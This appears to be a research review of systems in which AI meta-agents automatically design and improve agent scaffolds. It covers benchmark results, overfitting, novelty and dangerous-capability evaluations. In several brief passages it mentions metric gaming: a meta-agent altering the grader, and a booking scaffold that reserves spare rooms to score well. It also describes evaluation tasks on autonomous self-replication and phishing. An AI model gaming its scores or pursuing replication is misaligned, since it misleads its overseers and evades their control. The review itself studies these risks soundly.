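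The formula assumes that a wrong answer costs only the fee spent producing it. El and colleagues acknowledge that this suits tasks where something reliably catches mistakes. If nobody notices a wrong booking until six people arrive at an occupied room, accuracy is worth much more. If each mistake cost the office $1, the new agent in the example, which prevents six mistakes in every 100 requests, would repay the search after about 100 requests instead of 15,000. The measured break-even points are also for GPT-3.5 and short questions, so anyone using a newer model would need to put their own costs into the formula.

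### Meta-agents that improve coding agents

Later systems moved on to agents that work over many steps, especially coding agents. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) removed the division between the meta-agent and the agent it improves. In each round, the best version of their coding agent so far reads the archive, picks an improvement and edits a copy of its own code. A program then tests the new version. The formula for choosing the best version gives half the weight to the test score and a quarter each to low cost and speed.

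The search ran for 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost about $7,000. The agent's success rate on 50 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose unevenly from 17% to a peak of 53%. It was 47% in round 9 and 27% in round 13, then peaked in round 14.

Much of the early gain came from removing handicaps in the first version, which could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Each task also had a five-minute limit, and the agent saved time by giving itself tools for editing part of a file. Robeyns and colleagues note that the short limit probably lowered the initial score, so someone who starts with a good modern coding agent shouldn't expect a similar rise. The agent's score on a set of competitive programming problems rose only from 65% to 71%.

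The method helped little on maths competition problems and graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, the reasoning model in this experiment, scored 87% and 79% on them respectively by itself, but the agent built around it started at an average of 76% and barely improved. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning. The same kind of mismatch may have held back Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent.

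Meta-Harness, a 2026 system by Lee, Nair and colleagues, gives the meta-agent more evidence. *HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) reports that the meta-agent sees the source code, logs and scores of earlier scaffolds before it writes a new one. The logs can show why a design failed. *SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds that Meta-Harness keeps the designs with the best trade-offs between success and the amount of text the model has to read. *HARBOR* also reports that Meta-Harness beat hand-engineered scaffolds by 7.7 percentage points on LawBench, a benchmark of legal tasks, while using a quarter as much text.

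*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also makes the meta-agent predict the effect of each edit. It uses GPT-5.4 throughout and starts with a scaffold whose only tool runs system commands. In each round, the coding agent makes at least two attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of work done through system commands. A second agent reads the records and reports why the coding agent succeeded or failed at each task. The meta-agent then edits the scaffold and lists the tasks it expects each edit to fix or break. The next round tests these predictions, and the system reverses edits that didn't work.

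The meta-agent can't change the grader, switch to another model or give the model a larger reasoning budget. Any of these could raise the score without improving the design. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and gave these results:

| Scaffold | All 89 tasks | 30 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode (human-designed) | 47.2% | 33.3% |
| Terminus-2 (human-designed) | 62.9% | 40.0% |
| Codex (human-designed) | 71.9% | 56.7% |
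| Starting scaffold | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Best scaffold from the ten rounds | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The lead over Codex is four or five tasks, and Codex did slightly better on the hardest ones. The starting scaffold, which had only one tool, was already within about two points of Codex. This fits the earlier evidence that a strong model can do most of what it is capable of with a simple, sound loop.

Lin and colleagues then added each part of the improved scaffold to the original separately. A memory containing 12 lessons raised the score to 75.3%, better tools to 73.0%, and automatic checks around the model's actions to 71.9%. The new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%, so a beginner who only asks an assistant for a better prompt would be changing the one part that didn't help on its own. The separate gains from the three useful parts add up to 11 points, but the full scaffold gained only 7, partly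 because several parts made the agent repeat the same checks.

The meta-agent predicted the benefits of an edit much better than its side effects. When it predicted that an edit would fix a task, it was right 34% of the time, about five times the rate for random predictions. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that an edit broke, about twice the random rate. A user therefore can't rely on the meta-agent to predict what an edit will break, and has to test the whole agent again after every change.

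### Whether the gains survive on new tasks

Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to guide the search, choose the best scaffold and report its score. Luck alone can raise a score chosen this way. If ten identical scaffolds each had a 70% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and tried all 89 tasks twice, the best of the ten would score about 75% on average. This example overstates the luck in a real benchmark, where an agent solves some tasks every time and fails others every time. But edits can also suit the particular tasks used in the search, which would raise the score further.

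Wang and co-authors raised this objection in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026). According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the study, improved scaffolds can overfit the tasks used in the search and gain only marginally on unseen ones. Wang and co-authors also warn that researchers may overstate progress when the search and the final test share tasks. The rise from 17% to 53% reported by Robeyns and colleagues has the same weakness, because the 50 tasks used to measure it also determined which version of the agent led the next round.

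Lin and colleagues' held-out results partly support the objection. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, their improved scaffold solved two more tasks than the starting scaffold (75.6% against 75.2%) and used 12% fewer tokens. When they tried it on Terminal-Bench 2 with three other models and two other reasoning settings of GPT-5.4, the score rose every time, by 2.3 to 10.1 points. These were fresh runs, so luck in choosing the best round probably can't explain all of the gains, but the tasks were the same, so the gains could still come from edits that suit those tasks.

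*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general failure on new tasks. Its system diagnoses failures and makes edits using training tasks, chooses the best scaffold using development tasks, and then tests it on tasks that neither step used. For software repairs, the three sets of tasks came from different software projects. All the systems in the table used Claude Opus 4.6. GEPA changes only prompts.

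| Held-out test | Starting scaffold | GEPA | Meta-Harness | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 (personal assistant tasks) | 53.0% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 62.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 37.3% | 42.5% | 35.3% | 46.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (40 tasks) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |

AutoSaddler gained nine or ten points on each test, while Meta-Harness's scores changed by +0.2, −2.0 and +3.3 points. This is weak evidence that Meta-Harness doesn't work, because the developers of a competing system ran the comparison and had to adapt Meta-Harness for some of it. AutoSaddler's gains are also uncertain. A second search on GAIA2 produced a scaffold that scored 58.6%, a gain of under six points, and the ten-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 amounts to only four tasks.

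Park and colleagues also tried AutoSaddler without the development tasks and without the step in which an agent reviews what each edit fixed and broke. The resulting scaffold scored 50.6% on GAIA2, slightly below the starting scaffold's 53.0%. This supports Wang and co-authors' point, since a search guided only by its training tasks did not improve performance on new ones.

In one edit from that experiment, the meta-agent added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of the ordinary message tool. After this edit, the agent failed 22% of the development tasks it had previously solved, up from 8%. In the full version of AutoSaddler, the meta-agent made a similar mistake in an early round, but the review step blocked it.

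SoL-Pi answers the objection differently. Liu and colleagues searched for ways to make an existing scaffold called Pi cheaper without making it much less capable. They used 535 tasks for the search and held out a separate benchmark, EdgeBench. In one case, their research agent noticed that Pi often edited a file and then made a separate request to test it. The agent first prompted the model to combine the two steps, but this was unreliable, so it changed the tool to accept both at once. The finished scaffold contains four such changes.

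| Model | Pi: score and cost | SoL-Pi: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8, $1,339 | 42.0, $894 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.8, $1,741 | 42.2, $1,158 |

The cost fell by a third with both models, even though the search had used only GPT-5.6 Sol. The score also fell, by less than three points. On Terminal-Bench 4, SoL-Pi solved 15 of 63 tasks and Pi solved 18, but SoL-Pi cost 26% less. EdgeBench was not entirely held out, because 11 of its 51 tasks were used to accept or reject finished changes.

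Liu and colleagues also report versions that score higher than Pi, at 47.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 50.5 with Opus 5. Each version uses only one of the four changes. The researchers chose a different change for each model by comparing EdgeBench scores, so these results are not held out. It is fairer to score each model with the change that worked best for the other, which gives gains of about two points with each model instead of 2.4 and 5.7. SoL-Pi is good evidence that automatic search can find savings that carry over to new tasks, but weak evidence that it can find more capable designs.

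### What people still supply

Every one of these systems relies on people for several things that a beginner might find difficult.

| System | Goal and tests | Starting code | Search budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Questions with known answers | A short framework and published designs | 25 or 30 rounds |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Four sets of coding tasks and a formula for weighing score, cost and speed | A working coding agent with several tools | 15 rounds, about $7,000 |
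| Meta-Harness, as run on GAIA2 by Park and colleagues | Graded training and development tasks | The benchmark's default scaffold | About 2,800 task runs |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 89 graded tasks and limits on what the meta-agent may edit | A framework and one tool | Ten rounds, about 32 hours |
| AutoSaddler, on GAIA2 | Separate training, development and test tasks | The benchmark's default scaffold | About 1,000 task runs |
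| SoL-Pi | 535 graded tasks and a limit on lost ability | Pi, an existing coding scaffold | More than 3,000 runs |

Most of the researchers used tests from published benchmarks, which other people had spent a long time writing and checking. AI can help make tests, but someone has to check them. Robeyns and colleagues prompted their coding agent to build two of its four sets of tasks. In one set, the agent had to find where a program defines a given name. Scores stayed low, and the researchers blamed poor data, because some of the definitions were in software that wasn't installed.

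*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* proposes to automate more of the process with two loops. The inner loop would improve a scaffold for one task, and the outer loop would improve the inner loop by running it on many tasks. The paper, from the company Sylph.AI, promises a product that would adapt an agent to any new field with "no harness engineering expertise required", but reports no experiments. Each task would still need instructions and a list of conditions for success.

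Even experts who choose improvements by hand can also make an agent worse. Sengupta and Wang, of JP Morgan, spent four rounds adding published techniques to a coding agent that solved 15 of 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks without them. The agent clearly beat that score in only one round, when it solved 17. It solved 13 when they added a step in which the model evaluates its own work, and 12 after three more techniques. Two of the additions had never worked because they were connected incorrectly, but the agent ran without showing an error. A non-expert who adds techniques suggested by an assistant one by one would be following much the same method, and would probably be less likely to notice that something was wrong.

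### What a non-expert could get from these systems

Someone with a working agent and a good set of tests could probably use a meta-agent to fix specific faults and reduce running costs without understanding the changes. The gains would be largest for people whose scaffold has an obvious handicap, like the coding agent that could only overwrite whole files. A coding agent could install and run the search program, and Hu and colleagues point out that the method needs only paid access to a model, with no special hardware.

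The tests would be harder to get. Suppose an office manager wants to know whether a new scaffold has raised the meeting-room agent's success rate from 70% to 80%. To have a good chance of distinguishing this improvement from luck, the manager would need to try each scaffold on about 300 requests that the search hadn't used, and know the right result for each. Fifty requests would be enough to detect a severe drop in the success rate, but not a ten-point improvement.

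The cost of searching for a better design depends mostly on how long each task takes. In most of their searches, El and colleagues tested 30 designs on 128 training questions, or 3,840 trials. That many trials can cost a few dollars when the questions are short. A single EdgeBench task cost about $26 with Pi and GPT-5.6 Sol, so 3,840 trials would cost about $100,000. AutoSaddler needed far fewer trials, but a beginner with a long task could still afford to test only a few designs.

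A meta-agent also can't alert its user that the goal is wrong. If the score counts only whether each meeting gets a room, a scaffold that reserves two rooms for every meeting and never releases the second would score very well. The office manager would notice this sooner than a programmer, but only if they thought to count unused rooms. When no program can grade the result, as with advice or writing, the user would have to judge every trial or trust another model to do it.

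The search needs supervision because it runs code that nobody has read. Hu and colleagues ran their generated agents in isolated environments and inspected the code by hand. A beginner could ask a coding agent to set up the isolation, but couldn't inspect the code. Testing on a dummy calendar would at least prevent a faulty design from cancelling real meetings.

A non-expert could get some of the benefit with a much simpler method. El and colleagues' results suggest that independent attempts work about as well as a search that builds on its earlier designs. The office manager could ask a coding agent for ten separate versions of the meeting-room scaffold, run each on 100 past requests and keep the best. The manager would then need to compare that version with the original scaffold on requests that none of the versions had seen. If the original does as well, the manager should keep it.

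## Is inventing new agent designs beyond current systems?

No, if a new combination of known parts counts as an invention. Current systems produce such combinations, some of which score higher than designs by experts. There is no clear case of a system inventing a part that no human had used. There is also little evidence on whether a system could invent a new principle of agency, because the systems that search for designs consider only those that run a language model in a loop.

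### Three grades of novelty

People who disagree about whether AI can invent agents often mean different things by "new". A new combination arranges known parts in a way nobody has tried. For example, the meeting-room agent might combine familiar steps in a new sequence by drafting a booking, searching past bookings for reasons against it, and then deciding. A new part does something no human-built agent has done before. A new principle of agency would produce an agent that isn't built on a language model in a loop. That agent would also have to differ from older kinds, such as chess programs, which chose their own moves long before language models existed.

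The line between a new part and a new combination depends on how finely one divides a program, because every program consists of known instructions. It is also hard to prove that no human had already used a part, because companies keep much of their agent code private and programmers often don't bother to publish small tricks.

Hu and colleagues had their meta-agent check that each of its designs was novel, and a new combination of existing parts could pass that check. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and prominent critic of language models, wants to replace the language model itself. Two people who disagree about whether AI can already invent agents may therefore both be right, because they may mean different things by "invent".

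### The case that invention is out of reach

One argument is that generated designs resemble one another. El and colleagues found that designs from automatic searches tended to get the same questions right. Agents show a similar pattern when selecting training data, which also involves proposing, testing and revising methods. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train an image-and-text model. Within ten rounds, Claude Code slightly outperformed two published selection methods. But in a session that Kang and colleagues describe in detail, only two of Claude Code's ten attempts tried a new type of strategy. Most of the others adjusted how many examples came from each source. Giving agents a list of strategies or a set of research papers didn't solve the problem.

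This shows what the agents tend to do, which isn't necessarily the limit of what they can do. When Kang and colleagues then required the agent to cite, implement and adapt a published method in every round, it began to try other types of strategy. It combined a method that picks the examples a model gets most wrong with a filter for noisy ones, and the result beat the published methods it was compared with, using a tenth as much data. So the narrow search came at least partly from the instructions. The agent's new method was still a combination of known parts, but the requirement to adapt published methods almost guaranteed that.

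El and colleagues' result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because designs that work differently can succeed on the same questions. And an inventor needs only one good new design, which could be among thirty mostly similar ones. Human designers seem to copy each other too, since many scaffolds are built around the same loop.

LeCun's argument is about language models in general. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that they are not the future of AI and that machines need a new approach to reach human-like intelligence (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His reason is that language models lack a structured understanding of the physical world, as summarised in SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026). His new company, AMI, will instead work on world models, which learn to predict how a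 situation will develop.

Even if LeCun is right about this, language models may still be able to invent agent designs. His view would rule this out only if inventing a design took human-level intelligence, which is doubtful for new combinations, since a scaffold can be a short program and a search can test dozens of them. Writing a scaffold is mostly coding, and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun grants that language models are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding.

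His argument is stronger when applied to inventing a new principle of agency. If he is right, the most capable agents of the future won't be built on a language model, and a language model may be poorly suited to working out what should replace it. But it could still help people build the replacement, as it helps them write other software. The existing searches don't cover such designs, so they can't show whether a language model could find one. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), for example, searches for a program that wraps a language model and keeps that model fixed.

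### Do better scaffolds reach more tasks?

A scaffold can raise a model's score without letting it do anything it couldn't already do. In their October study *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined how often this explains the gains from automatic design. They call a gain elicitation when the improved scaffold succeeds more often on tasks the original sometimes solved, and expansion when it solves tasks the original never solved.

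To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures, and it is zero if there are fewer than *k* failures. Averaged over all tasks, pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, and pass@n is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once.

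Suppose the meeting-room agent tries one request ten times and succeeds twice. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Now suppose two scaffolds each try four requests, with ten attempts per request. Scaffold A succeeds on two of the ten attempts for every request. Scaffold B succeeds every time on two requests and never on the other two.

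| Attempts allowed | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 53% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% |

B is much better for an office that makes one attempt per request, but it can solve only two of the four requests, while A can solve them all. A search that turned A into B would show a gain of 30 percentage points, even though the agent could solve only half as many requests.

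Kim and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the meta-agent and smaller models inside the scaffolds. They compared each improved scaffold with the original, and also with a stronger reference, which was the original scaffold running a larger model or using more reasoning effort. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from the facts of a case, the ranking reversed as the number of attempts rose:

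| System on LawBench | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original scaffold | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, improved scaffold | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original scaffold | 28.0% | 60% |

On a single attempt, the improved scaffold put the small model 16 points ahead of a much larger one, but the larger model had overtaken it by 11 attempts. Most of the small model's gain was elicitation, meaning that it more reliably solved cases it could already solve. With the original scaffold, it had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. With the improved scaffold, it solved 49 of those and seven others. Those 49 cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained in the single-attempt score.

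The improved small model finished only four cases behind the larger one, so the evidence that it lost its lead is stronger than the evidence that it fell behind. However, Kim and colleagues repeated the search three times, and across their three text tasks, the improved systems always finished below the larger model after 64 attempts.

The other two benchmarks let the agent gather information as it works. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from more than one article, and AppWorld has the agent operate simulated apps. On all HotpotQA questions together, the improved scaffolds put Qwen3-8B ahead of the larger Qwen3-32B on a single attempt. The results on hard tasks were less favourable. This table shows the share of hard tasks that each system solved at least once in 128 attempts:

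| Hard tasks | Original scaffold | Two improved scaffolds | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7% | 70.7% to 73.2% | 78.0% (larger model) |
| AppWorld | 82.5% | 88.9% to 92.1% | 92.1% (more reasoning) |

Neither improved scaffold beat the stronger reference on hard tasks at any number of attempts. Judging by the percentages, there were 41 hard HotpotQA questions and 63 hard AppWorld tasks, so the gap on HotpotQA is two or three questions. On AppWorld, the improved scaffolds solved four to six more hard tasks than the original, a modest increase.

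A small sample probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall on HotpotQA. All 40 scaffolds from an earlier search scored below the larger model on hard questions at every number of attempts. Kim and colleagues then ran a new search that gave more weight to hard questions. The single-attempt score on them rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but the share solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%. The search had again raised the success rate on the same questions.

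One question shows how expansion can happen. Answering it required the article on George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used its second search to repeat the question and never found the article in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold used its second search to look up the name found in the first. It found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The improvement came from retrieving the article, since the model could already answer the question with it.

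A scaffold can expand what an agent does without being new, though, since searching for a name the agent has just found is an old idea. A highly original scaffold could also just make an agent succeed more often. Kim and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of how useful generated designs are than of whether AI can invent new ones. Comparison with a stronger model is also a demanding test, which many good human designs might fail.

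The practical value of pass@k depends on whether anyone can tell which attempt succeeded. Kim and colleagues care about it because a self-improving system can learn from a single rare success. Pass@1 matters more to an office manager who gets one booking per request, and the LawBench scaffold more than doubled the small model's score on that measure.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) reports a starker limit. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both played text-based games and rewrote its own scaffold. Its progress rose by 15 to 39 points on four sets of moderately difficult games, but not at all on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. Zhou attributes this to the model's own limits and to scores that gave too little information to guide the search. Because the same model designed the scaffold and played the game, we can't tell from this experiment whether a better designer would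 have found a scaffold that worked or whether no scaffold could have helped this model play NetHack.

### What Meta-Harness discovered

Meta-Harness provides the best candidate for a component that no human had used. Lee and colleagues call several of its components "discovered" and report that these outperform scaffolds designed by experts, but don't claim that experts had never designed such components.

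The best documented discovery came from a search on Terminal-Bench 2 that started from a human-designed scaffold called Terminus-KIRA. The meta-agent's first two versions each fixed a suspected bug and also told the agent to clean up after itself. Both scored lower than the original. Because both versions included the cleanup instruction, the meta-agent inferred that this instruction was making the agent delete things it still needed, and tested the bug fixes alone. That version still scored below the original, but by much less. Three more attempts to change how the agent worked also failed.

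After six failures in a row, the meta-agent tried adding information instead. In the seventh version, the scaffold runs one command before the agent starts and puts the output in the first prompt. The output lists the files in the working directory and the available programming languages, installation tools and memory, so the agent no longer has to spend two to four steps finding these out. Similarly, the meeting-room agent could be given a list of rooms and the day's bookings with every request.

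The meta-agent's method was good engineering. It found a cause common to two failures, tested its explanation and changed direction when one approach kept failing. But people had already used the component it came up with. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes a scaffold made by the software company LangChain that maps the surrounding directories when the agent starts and looks for tools such as Python. The post appeared on 17 February 2026, the month before Lee and colleagues' paper, and concerned the same benchmark.

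The dates don't show whether Meta-Harness arrived at the idea independently. If it did, that would still be impressive, because rediscovering an idea independently takes much the same ability as discovering it. LangChain's scaffold isn't purely human work either, since AI agents analysed its failures and suggested changes. Trivedy describes human checking of those changes as helpful but not required, and he doesn't say whether a person or an AI first proposed mapping the directories.

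Two other discoveries look more like new combinations. One scaffold, which sorts text into categories, first uses five similar examples to choose a draft label. It then retrieves five examples that support the draft and five with different labels. The model then keeps or changes its answer. Retrieval and self-checking were familiar techniques. Choosing counterexamples based on the model's guess may have been new, though Lee and colleagues cite earlier methods that alternate between retrieval and reasoning.

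The other scaffold helps with olympiad maths by finding solved problems to use as examples. It uses keywords to sort each problem into one of four types, each with its own rule for choosing examples. The meta-agent made it by merging two branches of the search, one better at geometry and the other at combinatorics. The scaffold also helped four models that weren't used in the search, so its benefit wasn't limited to one model.

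Lee and colleagues tested whether these scaffolds performed well, not whether they were new. To show that a system had invented a part, someone would need to search published scaffolds for it and ask experienced builders whether they had used it. The LangChain post suggests that even a fairly quick search can find a precedent.

### AI systems in open-ended research

Meta-Harness got a score and a full record after every attempt. Someone looking for a new principle of agency might have no such feedback, because the right measure of success may not exist yet. Studies of AI systems doing open-ended research are therefore relevant, even though they don't concern agent design.

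The most direct test is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is being used on data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

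Both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents seem to have had more trouble testing and pursuing ideas than coming up with them. The two papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, each at least as high as the same paper's scores for quality, clarity and significance, and the agents' first hypotheses were similar to the original authors'. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets and abandoned them on weak evidence. In the personas study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five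 hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the experiments. The meta-agent in Meta-Harness, by contrast, changed its approach after six failures. One plausible reason is that each scaffold it tried produced a clear score, while an agent writing a paper has to judge for itself whether an idea has failed or was only badly tested.

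Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail at research. The graders also knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and found nearly all the same failures, so the results don't depend on a single model or scaffold. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

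Other projects have had more success. A system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The company Intology reported that a major conference had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues consider acceptance weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When a leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

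The AI companies' own figures are harder to interpret. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers multiple weeks. The model's 81-page system card, the document that describes its abilities and risks, doesn't mention this. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures saved labour, and a system could save weeks of work by running experiments that people had designed, without contributing an original idea.

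For agent design, the more encouraging results come from tasks with a fixed measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which AI agents outperformed human experts, including one at improving the scaffold of an automated research system. Scaffold design often has such a measure, so the two failures they report probably understate what a system could do with a well-specified design problem. The failures may better indicate how a system would do when searching for a new principle, where much of the work is deciding what to test and when a negative result should count.

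### Does a non-expert need a new design?

Most non-experts need only an existing design that is new to them. According to VentureBeat, LangChain's chief executive, Harrison Chase, says that Auto-GPT had the same architecture as today's best agents and faded because the models of 2023 couldn't run reliably in a loop. LangChain sells tools for building scaffolds, so Chase has no obvious reason to play down the value of new designs. If he is right, agents improved over three years largely because the models running in the loop got better.

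When the plain loop isn't enough, a designer can borrow from many published ideas. Liu and colleagues argue that cognitive science and older AI research contain solutions to many problems in agent design. They describe an agent that helps people decide what to say in a difficult conversation. It follows a theory of how speakers choose their words. The agent lists advice, drafts several messages, describes the people who will hear them, simulates their reactions and picks the best message. A non-expert is unlikely to know the theory, but an assistant could suggest it and explain each step. Liu and colleagues add that a design taken from a known theory is easier to understand than one found by a long search, which helps whoever has to maintain it.

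A new design might help with a task that every known design fails at, but a stronger model is often better to try first. On all three sets of benchmarks in Kim and colleagues' study, a larger model or more reasoning effort raised single-attempt success on the hardest group of tasks more than an improved scaffold did. Changing the model may take one line of code, but each request may cost more.

If an assistant proposes a new design, a non-expert will rarely be able to tell whether it is new. This hardly matters if they can tell whether it is good, but that is also difficult, partly because a crude measure can favour the wrong design. HotpotQA's usual scoring requires an exact match, so "Marcy Playground was formed first" counts as wrong when the expected answer is "Marcy Playground". Under that rule, the larger Qwen model scored below the smaller one, and Kim and colleagues had to use a more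 forgiving measure. A meeting-room test that accepts only "Room 5" could likewise reject a scaffold that makes the right booking but reports it in a full sentence.

A design can also contain an assumption that holds only for the tasks used to develop it. Kim and colleagues tried the scaffold that had done so well on LawBench with three new kinds of text. After 64 attempts, the share of tasks it had solved was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than the original scaffold's on all three. This was partly because of a rule that chose the prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. For long lists of short labels, the prompt allowed several answers at once, which suits criminal cases with more than one charge. The rule chose the same prompt for customers' questions to a bank, so the agent sometimes gave two answers when only one was allowed.

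Kim and colleagues found the rule by reading the code. A non-programmer couldn't easily do that, but someone who worked at the bank would notice that the agent was giving two answers to one question. They could then ask a coding agent to find out why. This works only if the person looks at individual results as well as the overall score.

Asking another AI system for its opinion is less reliable. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts that the other reviewers found much weaker, and the agents writing the papers gave its verdict too much weight. A non-expert who wants a new design to work could easily do the same. Unlike those agents, though, an office manager doesn't have to depend on reviewers and can check the calendar to see whether the agent booked the right room.

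## How do dangerous-capability evaluations assess help with agent building?

Dangerous-capability evaluations assess help with agent building only indirectly. They test whether a model can do, or help someone do, things that could cause severe harm. In the evaluations closest to this subject, evaluators ask a model to build or improve an agent by itself, rather than to help a non-expert do so. Developers' policies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. The thresholds for AI research mostly concern how fast leading laboratories make progress, so an assistant could help thousands of beginners build working agents without bringing its developer any closer to a threshold.

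### "AI development" as a dangerous capability

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of nine dangerous capabilities, which includes "AI development" alongside others such as cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the paper, and all three companies have since written their own capability thresholds.

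The entry lists three capabilities. A model might build new AI systems from scratch, including dangerous ones. It might find ways to adapt existing models to do better on tasks relevant to extreme risks. Or, as an assistant, it might "significantly improve the productivity of actors building dual use AI capabilities", meaning capabilities with both beneficial and harmful uses.

Writing a scaffold is mainly adapting, because it changes what an existing model can do without training a new one. Explaining to someone how to write that scaffold is assisting. A coding agent that turns a one-line request into a finished agent does both. But a model that is good at adapting may not be good at assisting, so a test of adapting can't replace a test of assisting.

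The entry doesn't specify how skilled the people receiving help must be. The word "productivity" fits people who already build AI and would work faster with help. But an assistant makes a bigger difference to a beginner who couldn't build anything without it, so it seems reasonable to count that help too.

Not every agent is relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues are concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which an agent that books meeting rooms won't cause. They also left many generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet, off their list of dangerous capabilities, even though these could contribute to a catastrophe. Now that so many people build agents, one could argue that helping them is a generally useful ability like browsing, rather than a dangerous one like weapons acquisition.

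Shevlane and colleagues expect the greatest danger to come from combinations of capabilities, and they note that a user or another AI system can sometimes supply one that the model lacks. A scaffold can also fill such a gap. For example, a model that can attack a computer network but loses track of long tasks might become dangerous once a scaffold manages its memory. Someone who helps build that scaffold contributes to the danger without supplying any knowledge of hacking.

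### Early tests of building an agent

METR, then named ARC Evals, ran one of the first tests of whether a model could build an agent. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied whether agents could gain resources, copy themselves and adapt to new difficulties, which they call autonomous replication and adaptation. They built three agents on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each one 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to carrying out a phishing attack on a consenting target.

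In one task, four agents each had to write a new language-model agent using OpenAI's service. All four failed, although assembling a known design like this is the easiest kind of agent building. One repeated the same mistakes when it tried to save a long text to a file. Another tried to use the new scaffold before finishing it. A third ended its work by accident because the new program used the same stop marker as the agent's own scaffold.

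The remaining agent gave advice on how to do the task instead of doing it, and then got stuck in a loop. This counted as a failure because the test was of autonomous work and graded only whether the agent finished the job. The advice might have been exactly what a person asking an assistant for help needed, but the result doesn't show whether it was any good.

Kinniment and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that casual users of these models could come close to autonomous replication without being able to train the models further. They did not extend this conclusion to later agents, partly because better scaffolds could make the same models more capable. Their caution was justified, because current coding agents write and test whole scaffolds. The failures of 2023 are therefore almost no guide to what a beginner can achieve today.

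### Tests in which one agent improves another

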